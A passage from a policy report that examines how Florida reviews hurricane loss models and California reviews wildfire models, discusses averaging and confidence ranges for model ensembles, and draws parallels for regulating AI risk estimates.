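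The Florida Administrative Code's *Actuarial Memorandum* applies these requirements to the document that an insurer's actuary writes to support a filing. The actuary must state that the insurer uses the same average statewide, say whether the average is weighted, and include the justification for any weighting.

The statute requires an insurer to justify the rate its weights produce, not the accuracy of the models. Two different sets of weights could both produce a reasonable rate, and the statute gives no rule for choosing between them. A straight average needs no such justification, although choosing which models to include is also a form of weighting. An insurer that averages only two of seven accepted models gives the other five a weight of zero.

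An insurer can also choose among model results without averaging them. Citizens Property Insurance Corporation, Florida's state-backed insurer, used to select the median result of four hurricane models. In its 2022 *Personal Residential Homeowners Rate & Rule Filing*, Citizens instead based its statewide figure mainly on the two highest results. It then chose a similar percentile of the four results in each territory, so the model that determined the figure could differ between territories.

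For flood insurance, both sections of the law mention only a straight average. Vendors have submitted three of the five flood models above to the commission, and the straight average of those three is $1.39 per $1,000. Without the Karen Clark & Company model, the average is about $2. If the commission accepted all three, an insurer could leave that model out but could not give it less weight than the others.

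A similar rule for AI would require an agency to use the same weights in every decision about the same risk, and to explain any unequal weights. The explanation should address the quality of the forecasts, which Florida's rule does not require. An agency that only had to show its pooled estimate was reasonable could defend almost any figure between 0.12% and 20%.

### Acting on a range instead of an average

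Averaging the models' estimates hides how far they disagree. The philosophers Roussos, Bradley and Frigg found in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that insurers sometimes compensated by raising the average, but had no principled way to decide by how much. The philosophers propose keeping several nested ranges of probability and using a wider one when more is at stake. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (2021) is their technical account of this "confidence approach".

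The scientists first decide how confident they are in each range, based on the evidence behind it. They can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one inside it. Managers then rate the stakes of the decision from 0 to 1, and a policy on caution determines how much confidence those stakes require. The decision-maker takes the range with that level of confidence and applies a rule such as maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result.

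One example is a contract that pays £100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. Ten models give yearly probabilities from 0.61% to 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. The expected payment is £720, and adding £5,000 for the cost of holding capital gives a minimum price of £5,720. Doubling the probability for safety would raise the price to £6,440. In the confidence approach, the scientists have low confidence that the probability is between 0.70% and 0.71%, medium confidence that it is between 0.68% and 0.76%, and high confidence that it is between 0.61% and 0.91%. The insurer rates the stakes at 0.75 and requires medium confidence, so it uses the top of the medium-confidence range, 0.76%, and charges at least £5,760.

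With this method, scientists make the scientific judgements and the people responsible for the money decide how much risk to accept. For AI, outside evaluators could supply the ranges and a government could decide how cautious to be. But the example is easy because the highest model's estimate is only 1.5 times the lowest. Requiring high confidence would raise the price by £150, to £5,910.

One objection is that choosing the ranges takes as much judgement as choosing the weights they replace. In the example, even the widest range leaves out the highest model estimate, 0.92%. The technical paper discusses several ways to use model results in the method, so users still have to choose among them. Roussos had also cited an argument that a set of climate models gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty, and thought it applied to hurricane models. If so, even the full range of model results could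 be too narrow.

A small change in the stakes can also reverse the decision if it crosses the cut-off between levels of confidence, so whoever sets the cut-off could decide the outcome. Take again the rule that would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. Suppose the medium-confidence range for the yearly probability is 0.2% to 0.8%, and the high-confidence range is 0.1% to 10%. With the medium-confidence range, the worst expected loss without the rule is $800 million a year, and a regulator using maximin would reject the rule. With the high-confidence range, the worst expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the regulator would adopt it.

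For the largest AI risks, the stakes would always be close to the maximum, so a cautious government would use the widest range every time. Its decision would then depend on the highest estimate the scientists had included in that range. Maximin also leads to no clear choice if restricting AI could do great harm too, for example by delaying medical treatments. The government would need a range for that harm as well, and the answer could depend on which range was wider.

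## Florida's review of hurricane models

A Florida home insurer can rely on one hurricane model or average several, but the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology must first accept each one. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) contains the current acceptance rules. The commission also publishes its reviewers' reports on individual models, so outsiders can see much of what it checks.

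### The commission and its legal task

The commission, which the state legislature created in 1995, decides whether models and methods are accurate or reliable. Florida's Office of Insurance Regulation, not the commission, approves rates.

A finding of acceptability still has legal force. Insurers must use accepted methods in their rate filings and can keep using an accepted model for 120 days after its acceptance expires. The Florida Statutes also require the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund to use accepted methods, as far as feasible, when setting the premiums it charges insurers. A similar law for AI would let a developer cite a risk estimate to a regulator only if a public body had accepted the version of the risk model that produced it.

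The commission has twelve seats. Six go to people who hold particular jobs: the insurance consumer advocate; the heads of the catastrophe fund, Citizens and the state's emergency management agency; the actuary on the fund's advisory council; and an actuary from the Office of Insurance Regulation. The governor appoints a structural engineer. Florida's Chief Financial Officer fills the other five seats with an actuary from a sizeable home insurer and four university experts, one each in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology.

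All five of the Chief Financial Officer's seats were vacant in November 2025. They were still vacant on 25 August 2026, according to the letterhead on the acting chair's letters to the vendor Moody's (Martin, 2025). These members' terms end when the Chief Financial Officer who appointed them leaves office, which may explain why the seats emptied together but not why they stayed empty for more than a year.

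The commission needs seven members for a vote, and exactly seven seats are filled, so one absence stops official business, although members can attend remotely. A majority of those present decides, which means four people could accept a model. None of the seven holds a seat reserved for a meteorologist or a statistician. Two run organisations that use the models, the catastrophe fund and Citizens. The commission regards such general conflicts of interest as unavoidable among experts, and bars members from voting only if they stand to gain or lose directly.

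The commission still gets specialist advice from its Professional Team, eleven contractors who include three meteorologists and two statisticians, but the commission makes the decisions. A panel reviewing AI risk estimates would need seats for each kind of expertise the estimates draw on, and a rule against voting while those seats are empty.

### From submission to vote

The commission revises its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, and each revision starts a new round of reviews.

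| Stage | Date under the 2025 standards |
|---|---|
| Commission adopts the standards | October 2025 |
| Vendors submit their models | By 1 November 2026 |
| Commission checks the submissions | January 2027 |
| Professional Team visits vendors | January to April 2027 |
| Team makes further visits if necessary | April to May 2027 |
| Commission votes | May to July 2027 |
| Acceptance expires | 1 November 2029 |

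Verisk's latest review, under the 2023 standards, went through the same main stages two years earlier. The vendor first submits a public document explaining how its model meets each standard. The commission then lists any "deficiencies", which are places where the documentation is missing, unclear or contradictory. It separately lists "issues", which concern how the model works and whether its theory is sound. A vendor that does not correct its deficiencies by the deadline has to wait for the next round.

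In January 2025 the commission found three deficiencies in Verisk's submission. Verisk had left out its analyses of Hurricanes Irma and Michael and the total number of its building damage curves, and had answered only half of another question. Checking for such omissions requires little expertise. A similar check for AI would stop a review until the developer had supplied every assumption and answered every question.

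The Professional Team then visits the vendor. The state hires and pays the team's members and sends the vendor the team's questions in advance. The team can read the source code and inspect the data. It also watches the model run, so that the vendor cannot recalibrate it to produce the desired results. The team may say that a model fails a standard but may not tell the vendor how to fix it. A vendor that disagrees can argue its case before the commission.

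The commission then holds a closed session on trade secrets. The legislature authorized these sessions in 2005 because competitors can attend the public meetings. Staff clear the room of outsiders and their belongings, and the vendor collects all notes and numbered handouts at the end. The vendor has to present the secret material because team members may not discuss it with commissioners, except to confirm that it matches what the team saw during its visit. The state records the session but does not release the recording.

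Commissioners cannot vote in the closed session, and it doesn't require a quorum, so a member who missed it could still vote on the model. An AI review could use a closed session for dangerous technical details as well as commercial secrets, and the developer would then have to defend its estimate in public.

At the public meeting, the vendor has to present evidence that its model meets each standard. The members then vote by roll call on each of six groups of standards, and any member can ask for a separate vote on one standard. A model that fails one standard fails the review, though the vendor has thirty days to appeal. If the model passes, the chair sends a letter that names the accepted version, the software it runs on and the date the acceptance expires. An acceptance for an AI risk estimate would also need a named version and an expiry date, but a term of two years or more would be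 far too long.

### What the visit to Verisk found

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk describes a visit from 24 to 27 March 2025. Forty-eight people took part for Verisk, including three outside peer reviewers. The Professional Team sent five reviewers and an observer.

On 20 March, four days before the visit, Verisk supplied new versions of four forms because it had used the wrong historical event set to complete the originals. Some of these forms compare the model's losses with past losses, so the mistake could have misled reviewers about how well the model fitted history. The model did not change. The report does not record who noticed the mistake, but it was not among the three deficiencies that the commission had listed in January.

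During the visit, the team wanted to know more about the order of the steps in Verisk's calculation of surface winds. It read the source code and found that it matched Verisk's documentation, which a review of documents alone could not have shown. The reviewers had not reached a consensus when some had to travel home, so they continued online for another day the following week. They also asked Verisk to explain the calculation to the commission in the closed session.

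The team also questioned changes in the results. Florida's average loss cost had risen by 8.1% since the last accepted version of the model, mostly because of updates to the storm record and the event set. Those updates had changed loss costs by up to 25% in several counties. Verisk explained that it had added the 2021 and 2022 hurricane seasons. Hurricanes Ian and Nicole had raised the estimated risk in some places, while two more seasons without a landfall had lowered it in others. In the Panhandle, the decrease reversed an increase that had followed Hurricane Sally in 2020.

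After checking that the changes followed logically from the new data, the team accepted these explanations and found that the model met the standard. It did not consider whether two seasons should affect prices so much, because its job is to verify information, not to judge whether a model is appropriate. The commission later accepted the model.

Reviewers of an AI risk estimate could likewise rerun the calculation from the original code and data and ask the developer to explain every large change since the previous version.

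### The six groups of standards

The 2025 edition has 38 standards. The last column of the table suggests what each group could cover for AI.

| Group | Number | Subjects for hurricanes | Equivalent for an AI risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Scope, staff qualifications, use of AI, editing | Who made the estimate, for what purpose and with which tools |
| Meteorological | 6 | Storm record, storm frequency, winds | How often attacks or dangerous failures begin |
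| Statistical | 6 | Fit to data, sensitivity, uncertainty, past losses | The same tests, applied to the AI risk model |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, effect of protective features | How often attempts succeed, what damage they do, effect of safeguards |
| Actuarial | 8 | Insured property, deductibles, loss costs | Who and what the estimate covers, and how it counts harm |
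| Computer | 10 | Code, documentation, testing, security | The same checks on the code and data behind the estimate |

The commission uses three tools to check whether a model meets each standard. A disclosure is a question that the vendor answers in the public submission. A form is a set of results in a fixed format, which makes vendors' answers comparable. An audit item is something the Professional Team inspects, usually during its visit.

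One standard, for example, requires a model's winds to be consistent with those observed in past Florida hurricanes. In a disclosure, the vendor describes how the model handles storms as different as Charley, Wilma, Irma and Michael. On a form, the vendor provides maps of the highest sustained wind speeds. For an audit item, the team compares the model's winds with observations from those four storms.

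The same four parts could apply to a risk estimate for an AI-assisted cyberattack. The standard could require estimated success rates to be consistent with known attacks. The developer would explain its method in a disclosure and enter the probability of each stage in a form. The auditors would read the experts' original answers.

Few of the scientific standards have a numerical pass mark. Most require a vendor's choices to be "justified" or consistent with current scientific literature. One exception requires the standard error from chance variation in the simulation to be less than 2.5% of the estimated loss cost. Vendors can meet that limit by simulating more years, but there is no equivalent limit on model uncertainty.

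### Testing models on the same imaginary storms

The commission uses a form to show how a model's results depend on its inputs. The commission supplies a spreadsheet with 100 random combinations of storm characteristics for each of three hurricane strengths, Categories 1, 3 and 5. The characteristics include the pressure at the storm's centre, the distance from the centre to the strongest winds, and the storm's forward speed. For a Category 5 storm, the central pressure varies between 900 and 920 millibars and the distance to the strongest winds between 5 and 25 miles. The vendor runs these storms through its model and reports the loss costs.

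Another input is the factor that converts winds higher in the atmosphere to winds at the surface. In the spreadsheet, this factor ranges from 0.80 to 0.95 where the winds are strongest. A wind of 150 miles an hour aloft could therefore be 120 to 142.5 miles an hour at the surface, making the storm either a Category 3 or a Category 4 hurricane.

The vendor uses the results for two analyses. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the loss changes when an input changes. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the spread of possible losses would shrink if the input were known exactly. Suppose raising central pressure by one standard deviation lowers the loss by 0.8 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear and the inputs are independent, knowing the pressure would remove 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in losses. Research on pressure would then be more useful than research on an input that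 accounted for 5%.

Because every vendor starts from the same storms, a reviewer can see how differently the models respond to them. The comparison is inexact because vendors can convert the commission's values to their own models' ranges. The test also leaves out much of the uncertainty. All the named inputs describe a storm that already exists, so the test doesn't vary how often storms happen, and it doesn't require vendors to vary their damage curves.

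At present, only new vendors and those that have changed their wind calculations in ways that could affect the results have to submit this form. The commission will require it from every vendor under the 2027 standards and under at least every second edition after that. An AI version would give all modellers the same file of values for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate. Any differences in their results would then come from their calculations.

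### Reproducing known losses

Models also have to reproduce insurers' losses from past hurricanes without bias. The vendor must use data from more than two insurers, including Citizens. The data must cover Irma, Michael and Ian, as well as Helene and Milton if data for those storms are available. The vendor compares actual and modelled losses by county, type of construction and similar categories. It must use winds from its own model instead of a published reconstruction of the storm, so the comparison tests the wind calculation as well as the damage curves.

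Comparing a model's estimated losses with Citizens' claims is a useful test, but vendors may have used some of the same claims to build their damage curves, which would make a good match weaker evidence that the model is accurate. Vendors can also treat the comparison as a trade secret.

Another standard compares the average yearly loss from historical storms with the average from the model's event set. The difference must be "reasonable", and the vendor has to report a 95% confidence interval for it. Hurricane losses vary so much from year to year that very different models could pass. Suppose 120 years of storms would have caused average losses of $4 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $14 billion. The standard error of that average is $1.3 billion, so any model with an average between about $1.5 billion and $6.5 billion is statistically consistent with the record.

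Reviewers could similarly test an AI risk model on the damage from recent ransomware attacks before anyone used it to estimate the damage from worse ones. This test would cover only the kinds of attack that had already happened.

### Signed certifications

Every submission includes seven signed forms, one for each group of standards and one for the editing. The people who sign certify that the model meets the standards in their field and that the related documents are accurate, unbiased and complete. They also certify that they followed their profession's ethical code and that nobody influenced their opinion. They must sign again after any change to the model or the submission.

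The commission specifies the experts' qualifications. For example, the meteorologist needs an advanced degree, and the actuary must belong to a professional society. Under the 2025 standards, the engineer must have a Florida licence.

The signatories can be the vendor's own employees or consultants, so these are not independent opinions. But signing puts a named person's professional reputation at risk, which probably matters most to engineers and actuaries, who could lose a licence or membership. Signatures did not prevent Verisk's mistake with the historical event set, even though its experts would have had to certify the original forms too.

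The vendor must also list any outside peer reviews, any criticisms from them that remain unresolved, and its relationships with the reviewers. It must report lawsuits and government challenges to the credibility of its American hurricane models. For an AI risk estimate, a named expert could sign off on each group of inputs, and the developer could publish any criticisms it has not resolved.

### Vendors' own use of AI

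When the commission checked Verisk's submission in January 2025, it listed the use of AI as an issue to discuss during the visit. That October it adopted two standards on AI. The first requires vendors to document their policy on AI and how they use it in the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial parts of their models. For each use, they must record the type of AI model, the data, the training procedure and how they measured its effectiveness. The second requires vendors to give the Professional Team their policy and procedures for using AI in software engineering.

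The first standard requires documentation but sets no minimum level of performance. It also requires no disclosures. The Professional Team inspects the details and the commission sees some of them in the closed session, so the public may learn little beyond the vendor's general statement that it complies.

If several vendors used the same AI system to classify storm damage, their models might share its errors. Someone could detect this from the new records, but only by comparing them across vendors. Reviewers of AI risk estimates would need the same information whenever a language model supplied some of the numbers. Murray and colleagues provided much of this information for their cyber estimates.

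### Changes after acceptance

Vendors sometimes discover that the model their clients are using differs from the one the commission accepted. They must report this without delay, and the consequences depend on how much the difference changes the results.

| Type | Change in results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | The vendor documents the difference and acceptance continues |
| II | No more than 1% in any ZIP code's loss cost, and none in the first three digits of any probable maximum loss after rounding | The vendor has 14 days to correct the model, and the commission votes on the corrected version |
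| III | Anything larger | The commission suspends acceptance at once and withdraws it if the vendor does not correct the model within 60 days |

The commission suspends a model if the loss cost for even one ZIP code was $4.00 per $1,000 and should have been $4.05, a change of 1.25%. Accepted models differ from one another by far more than this. The rule ensures that insurers use the model that the commission reviewed, but it does not measure the model's accuracy.

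Planned updates have separate rules. If a vendor changes only the software its model runs on, it certifies that Florida's results are the same and can use the update for up to 60 days while it waits for approval. The acting chair decides whether to approve the update, with advice from two members of the Professional Team. Between June 2025 and August 2026, Martin approved 14 software releases for Moody's in 13 letters, each within three weeks of the request. These approvals relied on the company's signed certifications, although the chair can ask for the full results.

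A vendor can also update its ZIP code data between rounds, even if this changes some loss costs, as long as those changes follow logically from the new locations. It can propose changes that keep its hurricane and flood models consistent, and the chair decides whether these need a full review. Other improvements that would change Florida's loss costs normally have to wait for the next round.

A rule for AI could likewise require developers to report any difference between the risk model that reviewers accepted and the one in use. A 1% limit would make little sense for estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten. The release of a more capable AI system or the removal of a safeguard would be a better trigger for a fresh review.

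### Competition and innovation

The timetable can delay the use of new science. A vendor that develops a better method in December 2026 has missed the deadline for the current round. If the next round follows the same schedule, the vendor will submit the method by November 2028 and the commission will vote in mid-2029. Until then, insurers cannot use the method to justify their prices in Florida.

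Review also takes a lot of work, as the size of Verisk's delegation suggests. In 2025 the commission added three standards and made more than editorial changes to 31 of the other 35. The standards often require modellers to justify their methods from current scientific literature, which may favour established methods over new ones. RMS made a similar complaint over its five-year forecast.

Since 1995, the commission has held to the principle that its reviews must not restrict competition among vendors or "thwart innovation". It therefore cannot demand extra public documentation from a single vendor, because competitors could benefit. It has to require the same documentation from every vendor.

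New vendors have entered the market. The commission first accepted a model from Karen Clark & Company under its 2017 standards and one from Impact Forecasting under its 2019 standards. But its list of accepted models does not show how many vendors failed or never applied. Applied Research Associates had models accepted under every edition of the standards from 1999 to 2021 but none under the 2023 edition, and the list does not give a reason.

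The standards now let vendors adjust the historical storm record for climate change if they justify the adjustment and show landfall rates with and without it. Verisk has a version of its model for warmer seas, but the version it submitted in 2024 made no climate adjustment. That could be because review discourages new methods, or because Verisk had other reasons to prefer the long-term average.

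Delays would do more harm in AI, where methods and systems change within months. A reviewing body could accept new methods for review at any time and publish their results alongside the older method's until the review is finished.

### What acceptance establishes

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards. It says that accuracy cannot necessarily mean matching known facts exactly, because of the nature of hurricane modelling. A "reliable" model is one that consistently gives statistically similar results without inherent or known bias. Under these definitions, two models can both count as accurate and reliable even if one gives three times the other's loss cost for the same ZIP code.

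Acceptance is good evidence that a model works as its vendor describes, because specialists have questioned its assumptions, inspected its code and compared the losses it predicts with insurers' claims. These checks make it harder for a vendor to hide a mistake or change the model unnoticed. They don't establish that the model's storm frequencies are right or that its loss costs are more accurate than another accepted model's.

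The procedure does not explain why accepted models disagree. The commission reviews each one independently, including the state's own public model, and Professional Team members may not discuss other vendors' models during a visit. This protects trade secrets, but the people who know the models best are not formally assigned to compare them. A reviewing body for AI could add this comparison by running the accepted models on the same cases and publishing the reasons for the largest differences.

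## California's review of wildfire models

California began reviewing wildfire models in 2025. Its procedure ends with a list of the information that an insurer must file if it uses the model to set prices, unlike Florida's review of hurricane models, where the last step is a vote on whether the model meets the state's standards.

### Why California relied on past claims

For decades, California made home insurers estimate wildfire costs from past claims. Under *Catastrophe Adjustment*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, insurers replaced each year's actual catastrophe losses with an average over at least 20 years. They could use models for earthquakes and could also use them to decide which homeowners should pay more for fire cover, but they could not use them to set the total they collected for wildfires.

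Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, was a further obstacle because it makes public whatever an insurer gives the state's insurance commissioner to support a rate. Vendors regard much of their models' contents as trade secrets. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog argued in *California Should Build A Public Model to Predict Wildfire Risk* (2023) that the measure barred private models because the public could not scrutinise or verify them.

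But averages of past claims jump after a bad year, as Florida's hurricane premiums did after Andrew, and stay high until that year drops out of the record. California had two such years in a row. The consulting firm Milliman (2022), working for two insurance industry groups, estimated that the fires of 2017 and 2018 cost the state's home insurers about twice their total underwriting profits from the previous 26 years.

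Since 12 December 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Use of Catastrophe Models* has let insurers base their wildfire costs on a model if they commit to covering more property in fire-prone areas. One option is to reach a market share in those areas equal to 85% of their share elsewhere, so an insurer with 10% of the market in safer areas would need 8.5% in fire-prone ones. Another is to increase their coverage of fire-prone areas by 5%.

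The insurer must also show that its model uses the best available science and that its use of the model gives "the most actuarially sound estimate" of losses. As written, this test is stricter than Florida's, which several models with very different results can pass. But the regulation does not require the insurer to compare its model with any other.

### From petition to determination

The list the procedure produces is called a pre-application required information determination. The procedure's rules are in the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*. Anyone can petition for a review, and the insurance department can start one itself. A department official called the Model Advisor runs each review, with outside consultants if necessary. Kara Voss was the first Model Advisor.

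Anyone can also ask, within five business days of the public notice, to take part in the review. Participants must disclose any commercial interest in the model and accept restrictions on sharing confidential material. They can then demand documents and testimony from the vendor and cross-examine other parties' experts. A vendor may decline to take part in the review of its model, but it must still answer subpoenas. The Model Advisor must normally close the record within 90 business days of the confidentiality order and decide within another 15 business days.

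Consumer groups can claim their costs only after the commissioner decides an insurer's rate application that relies on the determination, so they get nothing if no insurer uses the model. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) warned that the participation rules would make it riskier to represent consumers. When Voss (2025) granted *Consumer Watchdog's Petition to Participate and Notice of Intent to Seek Compensation* for one review, she told the group it would have to explain why the nearly twenty issues it had raised were necessary to the determination.

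The department's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) sets out what a review covers. It is organised much like Florida's standards, with general, hazard, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing sections. Each section has guidelines and questions for the vendor, and an appendix contains test cases. Under one guideline, the hazard, vulnerability and actuarial components must each be sound, and none may compensate for bias in another. This matters because a model that overestimates how often fires occur and underestimates the damage could still match past losses.

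A vendor under review can answer the checklist through its usual client documents, presentations or written replies, and its experts do not have to sign certifications. An insurer that uses an unreviewed model must submit the whole checklist with its rate application.

| Model | Review began | Outcome | Outside participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk 4.0.0 | 20 February 2025 | Determination, 24 July 2025 | Consumer Watchdog, Stanford researchers, Lloyd Dixon of the research organisation RAND |
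| Moody's RMS 2.0.2 | 21 February 2025 | Determination by 1 August 2025 | The same three |
| Karen Clark & Company 3.0 | 27 February 2025 | Determination, 31 July 2025 | Stanford researchers and the California Fire Safe Council, both of whom withdrew |
| Cotality 22.1 | 3 March 2025 | Declined, 30 May 2025 | Consumer Watchdog |

After the withdrawals, the Model Advisor held all ten meetings on the Karen Clark & Company model with only the vendor, according to the California Department of Insurance's notice of that determination (2025). Giving people the right to take part does not guarantee that anyone will question the vendor.

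### Whether California "approved" the models

Voss wrote in the Verisk notice, *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025), that the purpose was "identifying a set of required model information to be publicly provided to the Commissioner" with a rate application. Press reports went further and described an approval. Musselwhite (2025) wrote in Reinsurance News that the department was "approving" the model for use by insurers, and InsuranceNewsNet's *California's property insurance apocalypse* called it the "first approved" catastrophe model.

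That was legally wrong, because an insurer still has to justify its use of the model in each application. But the department's wording made the mistake easy to make. Voss also wrote that the required information "establishes the model meets applicable regulatory standards", which sounds like a finding about the model itself.

She had good evidence for a narrower finding, that the model works as Verisk described it. She had held 13 meetings with Verisk and the outside participants, reviewed the company's confidential documents, and given Verisk test inputs to see how the results responded to changes in vegetation, buildings and policy terms. The results agreed with the methods Verisk had described, but this is weak evidence that the model's estimates of wildfire losses are right.

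The Cotality case shows that the procedure can screen out a model. Voss stopped that review after seeing Cotality's answers to the checklist. In *Declination to Specify Required Model Information* (2025), she cited the requirements to use the best available science, including on reducing fire risk, and concluded that she could not specify a set of information for that version. She did not publicly identify the fault. Insurers could still try to use the model if they disclosed everything the commissioner asked for. Cotality began another review, of version 25.1, in January 2026. In August it returned with a new model, which Intelligent Insurer's *Third time lucky?* (2026) counted as its third attempt.

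A determination is valid for four years unless the vendor makes a substantive change to the model. After such a change, a new review can consider only whether and how to update the determination. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for a substantive change, whereas in Florida an unplanned change of more than 1% in a single ZIP code's loss cost suspends acceptance. This could cause disputes, because a vendor's threshold may differ from the department's. Moody's, for example, gives a new version number to changes that users would consider significant, and replaces the current version when a change falls below its "significant loss threshold".

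Four years is also a long time for a determination on a wildfire model to stay valid. The department opened its reviews days before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which destroyed more than 16,000 structures, according to Insurance Journal. A vendor needs a new determination if it substantially revises its model to reflect those fires, but otherwise it can keep the old one until 2029.

### Trade secrets and public disclosure

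Proposition 103's disclosure rule covers information that an insurer gives the commissioner with a rate application. The procedure avoids the rule by having the vendor give its material to the Model Advisor before any application exists, and the commissioner does not receive it. When an insurer applies to use the model, the required information becomes public. The department noted in its *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025) that vendors control whether this happens. A vendor that considers the list of required information too revealing can keep its model out of California filings.

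All three vendors' lists are now public on the department's *Required Model Information* page. The Moody's document lists the model's sources of data on past fires, vegetation and weather. It also states that the model simulates 100,000 years of fires, that Moody's calibrated it using past fires larger than 100 acres, and that it lowers its risk estimates near urban areas because firefighters protect them. A fire scientist could use this description to dispute any of these choices, but not to rerun the model.

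Consumer Watchdog objected to the secrecy both before and after the reviews. In testimony, Consumer Watchdog (2024) called the separate confidential process "a clear violation of the law", citing a 2004 California Supreme Court decision that the disclosure requirement has no exceptions. In written comments that September, Consumer Watchdog (2024) said the regulation set no uniform standards and no minimum for public disclosure. The published checklist partly addresses the complaint about standards, but the department calls it guidance on scope, and a model does not have to pass every item.

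After the reviews, the group complained in *Broken Promise* that neither regulators nor the public would have access to the models themselves, so they could not test the rate increases the models would produce. It also accused the vendors of conflicts of interest, because Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, is the largest shareholder in Moody's, and the investment firms Vanguard and BlackRock are the largest in Verisk. The Verisk example is weak, since both firms hold large stakes in most big American companies. A simpler concern is that vendors sell their models to the insurers whose rates depend on them.

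The department had argued in its *Notice of Proposed Action and Public Hearing* that the procedure would let the public investigate how the models work while respecting trade secrets. In *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025), it defended the finished reviews as a thorough six-month process open to the public. It added that models, unlike past claims, could account for the billions of dollars spent on reducing fire risk. Moody's described its own analytics as transparent and science-driven. Verisk's Julia Borman said in National Mortgage News's *California allows wildfire cat models, waits for insurance industry reaction* that no insurer has to use a model, and that models add scientific information to the historical record instead of discarding that record.

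### Rate filings and disputes in 2026

By spring 2026, six insurers covering about a third of the state's insured homes had applied under the new rules. Each asked to raise rates by about 6.9%, and together they promised about 13,250 new policies, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article that Consumer Watchdog reposted. That is about 2% of the homes on the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort. The requests were smaller than many recent ones, but they are weak evidence about the models, because Proposition 103 lets consumer groups demand a hearing on increases of more than 7%. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask for less than their models would support.

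In September, Consumer Watchdog's director, Balber (2026), counted ten insurers seeking $571 million in increases and about 12,000 new policies, or $47,000 in increases per new policy, in *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes*. That ratio is misleading because existing customers would pay the increases for their own cover, and because rates also reflect costs other than modelled wildfire losses, such as reinsurance, which a separate new regulation lets insurers include. Isolating a model's effect would require comparing the wildfire part of each premium with what the 20-year average would have produced.

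In *Momentum continues to build*, the department interpreted slower growth in the FAIR Plan as an early sign of recovery. It acknowledged that growth had begun to slow in late 2025, before the approved filings could have had their full effect. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that the models helped.

The rules were also in dispute. In August, Court objected for Consumer Watchdog to a legislative working group's proposal to put the model rules into statute (*Assembly Bailout Plan Codifies Bad Lara Regulations That Cost Consumers $562 Million*, 2026). In October, Balber attacked new regulations that create an alternative way to review and approve rates, with less room for public challenges (*Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, 2026). The next commissioner, Jane Kim, may change far more. Ding reported that Kim wants the state itself to insure against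 wildfires (*New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance*, 2026).

California also plans a public wildfire model, which Consumer Watchdog had called for in 2023. A law passed in 2025 lets the department fund a group of universities to build it. The department's page about the project, *The California Public Wildfire Model*, listed June 2026 as the deadline for universities to respond and October 2026 as the expected date of the first grant. Outsiders, who now have only the vendors' documents, could run a finished model and compare its results with the vendors', as they can with Florida's public hurricane model.

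### California, Florida and other states

| | Florida, hurricanes | California, wildfires |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A twelve-seat commission, advised by a team of specialists | One Model Advisor, who may hire consultants |
| Standards | 38 standards, and a model must meet them all | Broad requirements in the regulation, with a checklist to guide the review |
| What becomes public | The vendor's submission, the specialists' report and the vote | The required information, once an insurer files using the model |
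| Who may take part | The public can attend open meetings but not sessions on trade secrets | Anyone the Model Advisor admits can question the vendor and see confidential material, under a nondisclosure order |
| What the decision means | Insurers may use this version in rate filings | Insurers know what to file with this version, and may still use models without a determination |

California lets outside critics see more of a model's workings during review than Florida does, but the critics cannot tell the public what they learned from confidential material. Florida publishes its specialists' findings. California could keep its broader access and also publish a report from the Model Advisor, with trade secrets removed, on the questions participants raised and how the vendor answered them.

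Heitfield found that other states rarely audit models. California was the last state to let insurers use catastrophe models to set rates. Insurance Journal reported that Nevada had approved Verisk's wildfire model, and that Karen Clark & Company said 24 other states had accepted its model for rate filings. "Accepted" may mean only that a regulator allowed a filing that used the model.

### Certifying an estimate or requiring disclosure

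An AI regulator could certify a risk estimate, as Florida certifies catastrophe models, or specify what a developer must disclose when relying on an estimate. Certification saves later decision-makers from repeating the review. But certification needs standards that reviewers can apply, and for most AI catastrophes there are no past losses to compare with the estimate. An official certificate could also make a number based on a few experts' judgement look better founded than it is.

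A disclosure rule can start before specialists agree on methods, and it allows rival estimates. California's version also makes publication a condition of use. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could cite an estimate to justify releasing a system only if it published the assumptions behind the estimate. Some details, such as the steps of a biological attack, would have to stay confidential permanently, so the regulator would need its own experts to check them.

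In California, the commissioner still decides each rate application and the insurer has the burden of proof, so someone has to act on the disclosures. An AI regulator would need a similar decision to make, such as whether a developer may release a system. Otherwise, the published assumptions might have no effect.

The regulator should report separately whether the disclosure is complete, whether the calculation works as described and whether the estimate is accurate. Reviewers can answer the first two questions with documents and test cases like California's, but they should not certify an estimate as accurate on that evidence alone.

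## Testing estimates against events

Reviewers have to compare an estimate with actual events to find out whether it is accurate, but rare disasters provide little data for this.

### What quiet years reveal

Suppose one model gives a disaster a 1% chance each year, another gives it 2%, and thirty years pass without one. The probability of thirty quiet years is 74% under the first model (0.99³⁰) and 55% under the second (0.98³⁰). Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.36, which measures how strongly the quiet years favour the first model. Someone who had considered the two models equally plausible should now give the first a 58% chance of being right. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 10 would take about 227 quiet years.

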